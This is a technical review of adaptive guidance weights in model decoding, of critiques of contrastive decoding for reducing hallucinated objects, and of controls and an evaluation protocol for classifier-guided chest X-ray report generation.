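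When a detector's list guides a general-purpose model, a reasonable approach is to start with a guidance strength of 0.5 and compare it with 0.7 and 1 on the same images. False objects, correct objects and off-topic additions need separate counts, because MiniGPT-v2's captions would look better if judged only on recall but worse if judged only on hallucinations. LLaVA's answer about the umbrella would pass a fluency check.

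## Letting the weight change with the image or the word

A fixed guidance weight applies the same strength to every word and image. Most words in a report, such as "there is a" or "the lungs are", need no correction from the expert, so a weight strong enough to correct a false finding may disturb ordinary phrasing. The expert is also more reliable on some images than on others. Any single weight is therefore a compromise, and several newer methods calculate a new weight for each image or token.

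CCD's token bias already adapts somewhat, even with a fixed β, because its size depends on the classifier's score. The anchor prompt doesn't reflect how sure the classifier is and can affect any word, so an adaptive weight would probably help more in the prompt-mixing step.

### Four ways to set the weight

The weight can depend on the base model's uncertainty, the disagreement between two predictions, the expert's confidence or the output of a trained predictor. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, use disagreement, which they measure with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

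$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no token in common.

The table applies these rules to the report that begins "There is a left-sided". The base model gives "effusion" a probability of 0.20 and "opacity" 0.50 with the normal prompt (p), and "effusion" 0.45 and "opacity" 0.35 with the anchor prompt (q).

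| What sets the weight | Formula | Weight here | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's uncertainty | w if max p < 0.4, otherwise 0 | 0 | "opacity" |
| Disagreement | 1 + JSD(p, q) | 1.05 | "effusion" |
| Expert's confidence | max q / (max p + max q) | 0.47 | "opacity" |
| Trained predictor | f(image) | Same for every word | Depends on the training |

The uncertainty rule keeps "opacity" because 0.50 is above the threshold, even though the base model's prediction is far from certain. The disagreement rule picks "effusion" mainly because AdaCAD's weight starts at 1, where only the anchored prediction counts. The divergence adds just 0.05 to that weight.

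When the expert is a classifier, the confidence has to come from its score s. One simple choice is w = w_max |2s − 1|, which gives 80% of the maximum weight at a score of 0.9 and 10% at 0.55. This formula could suit the anchor prompt. Applying it to the token bias as well would discount scores near 0.5 twice, because their log-odds are already small. The formula also doesn't protect against confident errors, which Lotfinia and colleagues found to be common.

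### Intervening only when the base model is unsure

Gan and colleagues combine the uncertainty and confidence rules in a method called BlendIn. If the base model's top token has a probability of at least 0.4, the software accepts it. Otherwise, it averages the two models' probabilities with the weight

$$w = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\max q}{\max p + \max q} + 0.1\,p_t,\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

q comes from a separate guidance model, t is that model's top token, and $p_t$ is the base model's probability for t. The second term gives the guidance model slightly more influence when $p_t$ is higher.

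The BlendIn experiments used text-only models, with small instruction-tuned models guiding larger untuned ones. They compared BlendIn with an earlier method that takes the guidance model's top token whenever the base model is unsure. On samples of 100 questions, BlendIn improved some scores by up to 50%, but the 50% gain was a rise from 0.10 to 0.15. On the full test sets, the gains were between 0 and 0.02, with confidence intervals of ±0.024 to ±0.062. These results don't establish that blending helps, though it may help a little.

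The sensitivity analysis covers one pair of models, in which a Qwen model guides a Llama model. The scores below are for math problems (GSM8K), factual questions (TruthfulQA) and safety prompts (XSTest).

| Weight | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Fixed at 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Automatic, in the sensitivity analysis | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
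| Automatic, in the main results | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

The last two rows should be identical, since both describe the default settings on the full test sets. According to the sensitivity analysis, a fixed weight of 0.5 is at least as good as the automatic one on every task. The automatic weight would still have a real advantage if the main results are right, because it matches the best fixed weight on each task without tuning.

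The main results' figure of 0.29 seems more believable. In the sensitivity analysis, GSM8K accuracy is 0.25 with a threshold of 0.3, 0.12 with 0.4 and 0.32 with 0.5. It would be odd for the middle threshold to do so much worse than those on either side, and 0.29 would fit between their accuracies. Gan and colleagues still recommend tuning both the threshold and the weight for each task if the first results are poor.

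They also found that model pairs with more interventions tended to do worse, especially when guidance affected more than about 20% of the tokens. But capping interventions at 15% made results worse, lowering one pair's math accuracy from 0.54 to 0.46. They attribute this to the guidance model often doing poorly at the same points as the base model. This could easily happen with X-rays. If a faint shadow is hard for both the base model and the classifier to interpret, an uncertainty rule gives the classifier the most influence where it is least reliable.

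### Does the timing matter?

An adaptive rule can look better just because it intervenes more often. Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. Their method changes LLaVA-1.5-7B's internal state, rather than its logits, when a risk score passes a threshold. The adaptive version lowers the threshold when the model's previous prediction had high entropy, meaning the probability was spread over many tokens.

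| Method | Captions with a hallucinated object (%) |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 53.0 |
| Fixed threshold | 32.0 |
| Lower fixed threshold, with as many interventions as the adaptive one | 30.5 |
| Adaptive threshold | 29.0 |

Half of the three-point gain from the adaptive threshold came from intervening more often, and the other half from better timing. Both halves are small compared with the 21-point drop from the fixed threshold. The entropy signal was also quite crude. On long captions, about 72% of steps had entropy above the top of the range the method uses to scale it, so the threshold was at its lowest for most of the text.

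Guidance that changes logits has the advantage that it can use the entropy of the current prediction to set the weight, because the base model produces its logits before the guidance adjusts them.

*Steer Where It Matters* (2026) also uses entropy, but it varies the maximum steering strength instead of the threshold, allowing stronger steering when the base model is less certain. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) uses unlabeled images to estimate how much visual evidence each token normally has, and it allows changes only to tokens with a stable estimate. This method reduced hallucinations in 11 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and increased the time per token by an average of 1.33%.

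### When the two predictions disagree

Wang and colleagues designed AdaCAD for text models that answer questions using a supplied document. An earlier method, context-aware decoding (CAD), extrapolates from the prediction without the document to the prediction with it, using a fixed weight. AdaCAD recalculates the weight at every token. These are the accuracies for Llama3-8B, with the weights translated into w:

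| Method | Weight | NQ-SWAP (document always conflicts with the model's memory) | TriviaQA | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy decoding | 1 | 47.81 | 85.70 | 60.38 |
| CAD | 2 | 77.94 | 40.20 | 49.08 |
| AdaCAD | 1 to 2 | 62.34 | 82.50 | 62.53 |

A weight of 2 is best when the document always contradicts what the model learned in training, but it ruins the answers when there is little conflict. AdaCAD does reasonably well in both cases but isn't the best in either.

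Wang and colleagues report that AdaCAD scores an average of 14.21 points higher than CAD across models and datasets. This overstates the benefit of adapting the weight, because they took CAD's weight from earlier work and did not tune it for these datasets. Ordinary decoding also uses a fixed weight (w = 1), and AdaCAD scores only 2.41 points higher than it on average. A fixed weight of 1.2 or 1.3 might narrow that gap.

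Wang and colleagues keep the weight at 1.3 or above for summaries, because the divergence tends to be low at the start of a long text, when the model writes generic phrases. In the effusion example, this minimum would raise the calculated weight from 1.05 to 1.3. If most steps in an X-ray report had similarly low divergence, AdaCAD would behave much like a fixed weight of 1.3.

A more serious problem for classifier guidance is that disagreement between two predictions doesn't show which one is right. AdaCAD raises the weight when the document conflicts with the model's memory, which makes sense if the document is trustworthy. But if a classifier wrongly detects a collapsed lung, the anchored prediction may differ sharply from the normal one, and the same rule would strengthen the error.

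### ThinkOmni's automatic scaling

Guan, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkOmni*, use two divergences to combine a multimodal model with a text-only reasoning model. The reasoning model never receives the image or audio, so it has the opposite role to an image classifier. At each step, the software compares three predictions: the multimodal model's with all inputs, the same model's with text only, and the reasoning model's. It then calculates

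$$r = \text{clip}(D_R - D_P,\; 0,\; 1)$$

$D_R$ is the divergence between the reasoning model and the text-only prediction, and $D_P$ is the divergence between the multimodal model's predictions with and without the image or audio. The reasoning model gets more weight when its contribution is larger than that of the image or audio. During the first five steps, the software also limits r to 0.1 times the step number. The final logits are

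$$z = (2-r)\,z_{\text{all inputs}} + r\,z_{\text{reasoning}} - z_{\text{text only}}$$

At r = 0, this formula gives twice the multimodal model's logits with all inputs, minus the text-only logits, so the image's effect counts twice instead of once as in the model's normal output. ThinkOmni therefore switches between two kinds of guidance and never turns guidance off.

This complicates the comparison with fixed weights. Guan and colleagues found that automatic scaling beat a fixed weight on both benchmarks they used for the comparison, but the fixed version had no term that amplified the image or audio. They also tested that kind of amplification alone, on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B:

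| Benchmark | Without guidance | Amplified image or audio only | ThinkOmni with a DeepSeek reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (math with images) | 66.8 | 66.5 | 68.8 |
| MMAU (audio) | 71.5 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| OmniBench (images and audio) | 42.1 | 43.1 | 43.2 |

On OmniBench, amplification alone gives nearly all of the gain. On MathVista, the reasoning model clearly contributes, and using a stronger one, Qwen3-8B, raises the score to 70.2. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of changing the weight from the benefit of the extra term.

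### Proxy tuning

Adaptive Weighted Proxy Tuning predicts weights from the image, but its expert isn't a classifier. It builds on a method from *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), which imitates the effect of fine-tuning a large model by fine-tuning only a small one. The small model generates text, and the method compares its logits before and after fine-tuning:

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + w\,(z_{\text{tuned}} - z_{\text{untuned}})$$

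If fine-tuning made the small model more likely to write "effusion" at a given point, the formula makes the large model more likely to write it too. The tuned small model is called the expert, and the untuned one the anti-expert. Both produce a logit for every token, so labels don't have to be mapped to words. But the method requires fine-tuning the small model on example texts, and all three models need the same vocabulary.

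A fixed weight can work well. In *ProxyThinker*, Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025) used 7-billion-parameter experts to improve the visual reasoning of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general-purpose model. They tried weights from 0.1 to 1.5, and those from 0.1 to 1.0 gave noticeable improvements. Accuracy on MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams, was 53.8% without guidance. With one expert, it rose to 55.1% at the default weight of 0.5 and 57.2% at the best weight. At higher weights, the results moved toward those of the small expert alone.

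### Predicting the weights from the image

Azim, Rahman and Mohammed (2026), in *Adaptive Weighted Proxy Tuning*, give each of the three models its own weight, which depends on the image:

$$z = w_1 z_{\text{base}} + w_2 z_{\text{tuned}} - w_3 z_{\text{untuned}}$$

A frozen vision encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, and a small trained network converts them into three weights between 0 and 1. This happens once per image, so every word in the caption gets the same weights.

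To make the training targets, Azim and colleagues captioned every training image with each model alone. They scored the captions against the reference with CIDEr and divided each score by the sum of the three. If the base, tuned and untuned models scored 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10, the targets would be 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Greedy decoding depends only on the ratios of the weights, so these are equivalent to taking the base model's logits, adding three times the tuned model's and subtracting the untuned model's.

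The targets give the untuned model a larger weight when its caption is better, but the formula subtracts its logits. The method therefore pushes hardest away from the untuned model on images that this model describes relatively well. This may not matter much in practice, because targets optimized for the three models together raised BLEU-4 only from 0.214 to 0.217.

The main results are averages over ten base models. ROCOv2 contains radiology images with captions, Flickr30k contains everyday photographs, and TextCaps contains photographs with text in them. Each cell gives CIDEr, then BERTScore. (CIDEr is on a scale 100 times smaller than in the guided captioning results.)

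| Dataset | Standard proxy tuning | Predicted weights | Weights optimized on the test caption | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCOv2 | 0.01 / 0.57 | 0.07 / 0.75 | 0.06 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.74 |
| IU-Xray | 0.01 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.73 | 0.05 / 0.73 | 0.04 / 0.71 |
| Flickr30k | 0.42 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.56 | 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.54 |
| TextCaps | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.56 / 0.50 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.48 |

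Predicted weights do much better than standard proxy tuning on all four datasets, and slightly better than fine-tuning. They also score higher on CIDEr every time than the weights optimized on the test caption, which Azim and colleagues describe as an upper bound. The optimization maximizes the probability of the reference caption, not CIDEr.

### Was the fixed weight tuned?

The fixed weight in the main comparison doesn't appear to have been tuned. Azim and colleagues searched for the best fixed weights only on ROCOv2, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

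| Method | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Standard proxy tuning | 0.02 |
| Best fixed weights | 0.09 |
| Predicted weights | 0.11 |

Tuning the fixed weights accounts for 0.07 of the 0.09 improvement, so adaptation added only 0.02. Adaptation also lowered the hallucination rate from 14% to 12%. The other three datasets have no comparison with tuned fixed weights, so their large gains are weak evidence for changing the weight with the image.

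Even this small advantage is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on ROCOv2, the BERTScore with predicted weights is 0.76 in one table and 0.79 in another, and the best fixed weights scored 0.76. The model's CIDEr on TextCaps is 0.69 in one place and 0.84 in another. One table lists a CIDEr of 0.08 and a BERTScore of 0.78 for the fine-tuned model, but another lists the same scores for the model without steering. If the second label is correct, guidance may have lowered BERTScore.

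Better evidence that the predictor distinguishes between images comes from ROCOv2, where its weights for the tuned model form two clusters, around 0.35 and 0.75. Azim and colleagues say that the lower cluster contains simpler images, such as normal chest X-rays, and the higher one harder cases, such as subtle fractures.

A sensitivity test multiplied the combined contribution of the two small models by a number from 0 to 2. On both ROCOv2 and Flickr30k, CIDEr was highest at 1.0 and stayed stable between 0.8 and 1.2, so a user can get the overall strength wrong by about 20% with little effect on CIDEr. The test used predicted weights throughout, so it doesn't show that they are less sensitive to such errors than fixed weights. It also suggests that small differences in weight between images don't matter much, and that any benefit from varying the weight comes from large differences, such as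 0.35 against 0.75.

The method reportedly adds only 0.033 seconds to the roughly 1.05 seconds needed per image. Azim and colleagues attribute this to running very small experts in parallel with the base model. By contrast, Guan and colleagues found that standard proxy tuning took 3.44 times the normal time per token, with a 7-billion-parameter base model and two 3-billion-parameter helpers. With larger experts, the slowdown is likely to be closer to that.

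Other systems adapt in more complex ways. *LEAD* (2026) trains gates that take in expert features at every step. *Multimodal Dual-Path Decoding for Medical Report Generation* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines a multimodal model with a language model through "dynamic fusion". Sun's team reports better results than earlier methods on MIMIC-CXR, but comparing whole systems can't show how much of the improvement comes from changing the weight.

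### Models with different vocabularies

Proxy tuning and ThinkOmni add the models' logits for each token in the vocabulary, so a token ID must stand for the same token in every model. Azim and colleagues therefore use only models from the same family. BlendIn can combine models from different families because it uses only the tokens they share. In the pairs tested, these made up at least about half of the vocabulary on average.

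Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, offer a more general solution. A byte is the basic unit of stored text, and an English letter normally takes one. Their software adds up the probabilities of all tokens that would continue the text with the same byte, which gives every model the same small vocabulary. They used this to guide Llama-3.1-8B with a tuned and an untuned OLMo2-1B:

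| Test | Llama-3.1-8B alone | Tuned OLMo2-1B alone | Guided Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (following instructions) | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (math) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The guided model makes large gains on GSM8K and MMLU and beats both of its parts. However, these tests are text-only, and generation is slower because an English token contains about 4.5 characters on average. An image classifier avoids the problem because the software looks up each label in the base model's vocabulary.

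### Choosing between a fixed and an adaptive weight

Adaptive rules replace a single fixed weight with several other settings. BlendIn needs an uncertainty threshold, AdaCAD needs a minimum weight for long texts, and ThinkOmni needs a warm-up schedule. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes CoCoA, a successor to AdaCAD that combines three signals and adds further constants. Adaptive Weighted Proxy Tuning needs training captions and a score to rank them. If that score is CIDEr, the predictor learns which model best matches the reference wording, not which one is most often right about the image.

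None of these experiments used a classifier with a fixed list of labels, so it is unclear how much an adaptive weight would add to a method like CCD. The gains in well-controlled comparisons are small, while poorly chosen fixed weights can be very harmful, so it makes sense to tune a fixed weight first. If the results still differ a lot between images, an easy next step is to raise the score needed to enter the anchor prompt, or to scale α with the classifier's calibrated confidence.

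A fair test compares the adaptive rule with two fixed weights on the same images. One is the fixed weight that performs best on separate tuning images. The other matches the adaptive rule's average weight or number of interventions, so that a gain can't come simply from stronger or more frequent guidance.

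## Checking that an improvement comes from the classifier

A guided model can score better than an unguided one for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The added prompt may make the wording more conventional, or the model may name more findings and get some of them right by luck. Research on contrastive decoding shows that such effects are easily mistaken for a reduction in hallucinations. The controls from that research also work for classifier guidance.

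### Why the gains from contrastive decoding are in doubt

Contrastive decoding methods for images run the base model a second time under worse conditions and extrapolate away from the result. VCD distorts the image, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction to the prompt, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of the image. The worse prediction should contain more hallucinations, so moving away from it should remove some from the output.

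Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, offer two other explanations for the improved scores. One is that the model answers "Yes" more often in general. On POPE, "Yes" is the right answer to half of the questions, but LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" to only 39.2% of one set, and to even fewer when the image was distorted. VCD moves the model away from its prediction for the distorted image, so it added "Yes" answers. Their share rose to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, the model already answered "Yes" too often (54.0%), and VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

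To test this explanation, Yin and colleagues built two sham methods that only encourage "Yes". These are the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about MSCOCO photographs:

| Method | Absent objects chosen at random | Absent objects that often appear with those in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 83.6% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 81.9% |
| SID | 87.9% | 82.3% |
| Sham: prompt adds "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% | 83.7% |
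| Sham: close calls become "Yes" | 89.6% | 83.6% |

The improvement may also come from the plausibility constraint, which these methods apply alongside the contrastive formula. If the model gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, ordinary sampling picks "Yes" 8.8% of the time. A constraint that removes every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability removes "Yes", so sampling always picks "No", as greedy decoding does.

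Yin and colleagues applied the constraint alone to sampling in nine tests, covering three models and three sets of questions. It raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for VCD, 1.2 for SID and 0.9 for ICD, all of which include the constraint. They conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all the gains, which is slightly too strong for VCD, where it accounts for about 70%.

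Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the test to captions and newer models. The table gives the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object, for 500 photographs:

| Decoding method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
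| Sampling with SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best for all three models. For the two newer models, the constraint worked better alone than with either contrastive method, so the contrastive part probably made the captions worse.

They also replaced the contrastive adjustments with random noise of about the same size and kept the constraint. With LLaVA, 51.4% of captions then had a hallucinated object, compared with 57.2% for VCD. For SID, the figures were 51.5% with noise and 51.8% with its own adjustments. The standard error for 500 captions is about two points, so noise probably isn't better than SID, but these results provide no evidence that SID's adjustments do more than noise.

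### Measuring whether an adjustment targets errors

A method that removes hallucinations should push harder against wrong answers than against right ones. Bendre and colleagues tested this on about 3,700 POPE questions that LLaVA answered "Yes", about 260 of them wrongly. They ranked the questions by how strongly each method pushed the answer away from "Yes". The AUC below is the probability that a wrong answer ranks above a right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

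| Method | Selectivity (AUC) | Average change in the log-odds of "Yes", wrong answers | Same, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

VCD's confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.55, so its adjustment may be unrelated to whether the answer is wrong. SID does better than chance only because it pushes right answers toward "Yes" more than wrong ones. ICD pushes in the right direction, but its changes are tiny compared with the median gap of 3.16 between "Yes" and "No".

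Adding the same constant to the log-odds of "Yes" on every question gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.89% for SID, the best of the three methods. Bendre and colleagues chose the constant using the test questions, but a single number can't overfit 9,000 questions by much.

Some of their evidence from captions is weaker. They report that VCD raised the logits of 66.5% of the hallucinated objects in LLaVA's captions, but this figure excludes any objects that VCD removed. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, which are a fairer sample, VCD raised the logits of 49.7% of the hallucinated objects and 53.3% of the real ones.

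The newest results are also more favorable to some contrastive methods. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, asked five-option questions about 2,000 photographs and compared the logits of true and false objects at the same position, before any filtering. They included AvisC, which uses attention patterns to construct its worse prediction. On the extrapolation scale, where w = 1 is ordinary output, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored as follows:

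| Method | Questions where the adjustment favors the true object | Accuracy at w = 2 | Accuracy at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

A higher weight helped the two methods whose adjustments nearly always favor the true object, and it hurt the other two. This makes sense because the weight changes the size of an adjustment but not its direction. But the direction can depend on the base model. With InstructBLIP-13B, ICD favored the true object on only 5.6% of the questions.

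Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with sampling, so the gains may also overstate how much these methods correct. If the worse prediction is just a less confident version of the normal one, moving away from it makes the model more confident, which raises sampled accuracy whenever the model already preferred the right answer.

A similar test can be run on CCD's token bias before generating any guided reports. It takes all the findings in the unguided reports and calculates the AUC with which the classifier's scores separate correct findings from false ones. If this AUC is near 0.5, no value of β will remove false findings without removing correct ones at a similar rate. This can happen even when the classifier's overall AUC is high, because the two models may fail on the same images. The same calculation on findings that the reports leave out shows whether the bias could help with omissions.

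### How far the critique applies to classifier guidance

Classifier guidance is less open to this critique because it adds information from outside the base model. The contrastive methods compare two predictions from the same model, and Bendre and colleagues found that the worse prediction still contained much of the information about whether the object was there. Subtracting one prediction from the other cancels most of it.

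They also tested an artificial adjustment based on a simple predictor trained on LLaVA's internal state to detect whether the object was present. Its selectivity was 0.885. A good classifier would provide a similar kind of signal, so there is no reason in principle to expect classifier guidance to fail this test.

The explanation based on the plausibility constraint doesn't apply to CCD's main results either. Zhang and colleagues' baseline already used greedy decoding, so CCD couldn't gain by making sampling more like it.

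The equivalent of a shift toward "Yes" is a bigger concern. In a report, this would mean naming more findings whatever the X-ray shows. From the formula for F1, one extra mention raises the score on average if

$$P(\text{correct}) > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

MAIRA-2's unguided CheXbert-F1 on the five common findings is 16.14%. If the score pools all the findings, an extra mention needs only an 8% chance of being correct to raise it. Many blind guesses about common findings would have at least that chance. A control therefore has to give the model a similar amount of guidance that contains no information from the image.

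### What happens with random classifier scores

Zhang and colleagues ran such a control on MAIRA-2 with MIMIC-CXR and the default weights, replacing the classifier's output with random values. The last column below shows the gain with random output divided by the gain with real output. "None" means the random run scored below the unguided model.

| Score | Unguided | Random scores | Real scores | Share of the gain that survives |
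|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 49.56 | 51.57 | 51.62 | 98% |
| ROUGE-L | 19.57 | 20.04 | 20.70 | 42% |
| Temporal-F1 (change over time) | 12.11 | 14.07 | 17.58 | 36% |
| RadGraph-F1 | 16.23 | 16.51 | 19.01 | 10% |
| CheXbert-F1, five findings | 16.14 | 16.46 | 27.05 | 3% |
| CheXbert-F1, 14 labels | 10.57 | 10.29 | 16.02 | None |
| RaTEScore | 50.82 | 50.29 | 53.32 | None |
| RadEval-BERT (clinical meaning) | 16.96 | 16.85 | 17.50 | None |
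| BLEU | 1.61 | 1.39 | 2.10 | None |

Almost none of the BERTScore gain comes from the classifier's reading of the X-ray. The anchor prompt probably caused it, since BERTScore didn't rise when Zhang and colleagues used the token bias without that prompt. An instruction that lists medical terms may make the model write in a more standard style, whether or not the terms fit the patient.

Research on CT reports shows that a more standard style can be misleading. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, found that one model, CT-CHAT, wrote the same normal report for 28.9% of scans. Across five systems, too few to establish a general rule, those with higher wording overlap tended to have lower clinical F1. The drop in BLEU with random scores suggests that CCD's reports didn't just become templates, but its higher BERTScore is not evidence that it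 reads the image better.

The clinical scores are much more encouraging. Replacing the classifier's scores with random ones removes about 2.5 of the 2.78 points gained on RadGraph-F1 and 10.6 of the 10.9 points gained on the five common findings. This is good evidence that the classifier's information makes the text more accurate by these measures. It also counts against the idea that any list of findings would raise CheXbert-F1.

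The percentages are rough. Zhang and colleagues give no error bars and don't say how many random draws they used or from what distribution. They report a 0.28-point gain in RadGraph-F1, but the true gain could easily be zero.

Random scores are also unlike those of a real classifier. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the anchor prompt would list about half of the labels for every patient, and MAIRA-2 may have ignored such implausible lists. A better control would shuffle the real scores between patients, so that each patient gets a realistic list from someone else.

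### Does CCD fall back gracefully?

From this test, Zhang and colleagues conclude that CCD improves results only when the expert is informative, otherwise "gracefully falling back to the base model's behaviour". The first claim doesn't fit the gains in BERTScore and Temporal-F1. The second goes beyond the evidence, because similar average scores don't mean similar reports. BERTScore rose by two points, so the text clearly changed. If random guidance corrected 200 findings and made another 200 wrong, the averages might barely move, but 200 patients could have a new error in their reports.

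CCD also has no fallback for classifier errors. Its formula doesn't detect bad classifier scores, so the weights stay the same whether the classifier is right or wrong. The results support the narrower claim that random errors do little damage to MAIRA-2's average scores at the default weights.

The test that Zhang and colleagues call adversarial uses random scores, which are right about as often as they are wrong. A harsher test would replace each score s with 1 − s, which makes a good classifier consistently wrong. A more realistic test would take the classifier's actual errors and count how often they appear in the guided report but not in the unguided one.

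### Three problems with the published scores

**The classifier and CheXbert-F1 share a list of labels.** The random run shows that this overlap alone doesn't create a gain, but it could inflate one. Software extracted the classifier's training labels from written reports, and CheXbert also extracts labels from reports. If both programs mislabel the same phrase, the classifier could learn the mistake and CheXbert-F1 would count it as correct. CheXbert-F1 also doesn't measure damage to the rest of the report. Guiding the model with half of the labels and scoring the two halves separately would show whether the findings without guidance get worse.

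The question-answering score ignores false findings, so CCD's gain on these questions reflects only higher recall. Zhang and colleagues reasonably point out that it is hard to decide which extra statements in a free-text answer are hallucinations. But ignoring false findings makes the score more vulnerable to over-reporting than POPE, where extra "Yes" answers lower accuracy when the object is absent. The paper reports no random-expert run for this task, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from simply naming more findings.

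**The weights match a sweep on the test set.** Zhang and colleagues appear to have checked CCD's default weights on the same images as the headline MIMIC-CXR results. Picking the best of several settings on the test data inflates the best score. If 12 settings were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the highest score would be about 0.4 points too high on average.

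A bias of that size couldn't explain the 2.78-point gain in RadGraph-F1, and every setting in the sweeps beat the unguided model on this score. But the bias could explain why β = 0.5 scored slightly higher than the other values. The test-set problem is therefore more a reason to doubt the recommended weights than to doubt that guidance helps.

### A protocol for choosing the weights

The following procedure uses CCD's weights, but most of it applies to any form of classifier guidance.

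1. **Divide the data by patient.** Use one group to calibrate the classifier, a second to choose the weights and a third for the final test. All images from one patient belong in the same group. If possible, the final test should also include images from another hospital.

2. **Decide what counts as success.** Choose one main score and a limit on harm before running anything. For example, the aim might be to reduce omissions without increasing false findings by more than 0.05 per report.

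3. **Test the weights together.** Five values each of α and β, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, give 25 combinations. Keep the cap γ at 10 at first. With both weights at zero, the output should match the unguided model word for word under greedy decoding, which is a useful check on the software.

4. **Calculate error bars by resampling.** Draw patients at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recalculate the difference between two settings on that sample, and repeat thousands of times. Bendre and colleagues used 10,000 resamples of images. The middle 95% of the differences gives an interval. If several settings are too close to separate, choose one with less guidance.

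5. **Run the controls.** Compare the chosen setting with the controls below on the tuning data, using the same prompts and length limits. Repeat the random controls with several seeds.

6. **Run the final test once.** Freeze the weights, the classifier threshold and the prompt wording first. If the result leads to a change in any of them, the next test needs new data.

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
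|---|---|
| Greedy decoding without guidance | A gain from less random sampling |
| Anchor prompt without any labels | A gain from the wording of the prompt |
| Average classifier scores for every patient | A gain from naming common findings more often |
| Real scores shuffled between patients | A gain from plausible lists that don't match the image |
| Random scores | A gain from any disturbance to the model |

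Shuffling the classifier's scores between patients is probably the most informative control, because it changes only which patient the scores are matched to. The classifier's contribution is roughly the difference in performance between the runs with real and shuffled scores. That difference can overstate the benefit, because another patient's findings may mislead the model. The guided model therefore also has to beat greedy decoding.

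An evaluation should report precision and recall separately, both overall and for each finding with enough cases. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues do this for CT reports, averaging over three runs. Their system, which gives a classifier's findings to a language model, had much higher recall than CT-CHAT (0.646 against 0.164) but lower precision (0.405 against 0.493). The F1 scores (0.486 against 0.189) don't show that a larger share of their system's stated findings were wrong. A hospital might accept lower precision in exchange for higher recall in a first draft that a radiologist will check, but probably not in a report that goes straight to a patient.

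Automatic scores can narrow down the settings, but radiologists should make the final comparison. Each reader should see the X-ray with the guided and unguided reports in random order, without knowing which is which, and mark false findings and omissions separately. At least two readers should mark a shared set of cases to show how much they agree.

If guidance reduces the share of reports with a serious false finding from 30% to 20%, the study needs about 290 X-rays to detect the difference with 80% power, assuming that errors in the guided and unguided reports are unrelated. It needs fewer if both reports tend to be wrong on the same patients. Including some reports guided by shuffled classifier scores would show whether readers prefer the classifier's information or just the style of the guided text.

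## Other ways to use the same classifier

Software can also use a classifier without changing token probabilities. It can put the classifier's labels in the prompt, use them to rewrite the finished report, or feed the classifier's features into the model during training. It can also use the extra computation to generate several reports and pick one based on the classifier's scores. Some of these methods work with any model that returns text, whereas guidance needs access to the logits.

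### Putting the labels in the prompt

The simplest method gives the base model the anchor prompt without changing the logits. It requires one run of the classifier and a slightly longer prompt. There is no guidance weight to set, but the user can choose the minimum score for listing a label in the prompt. The prompt can also include more detail than CCD's, for example by separating "likely" from "possible" findings.

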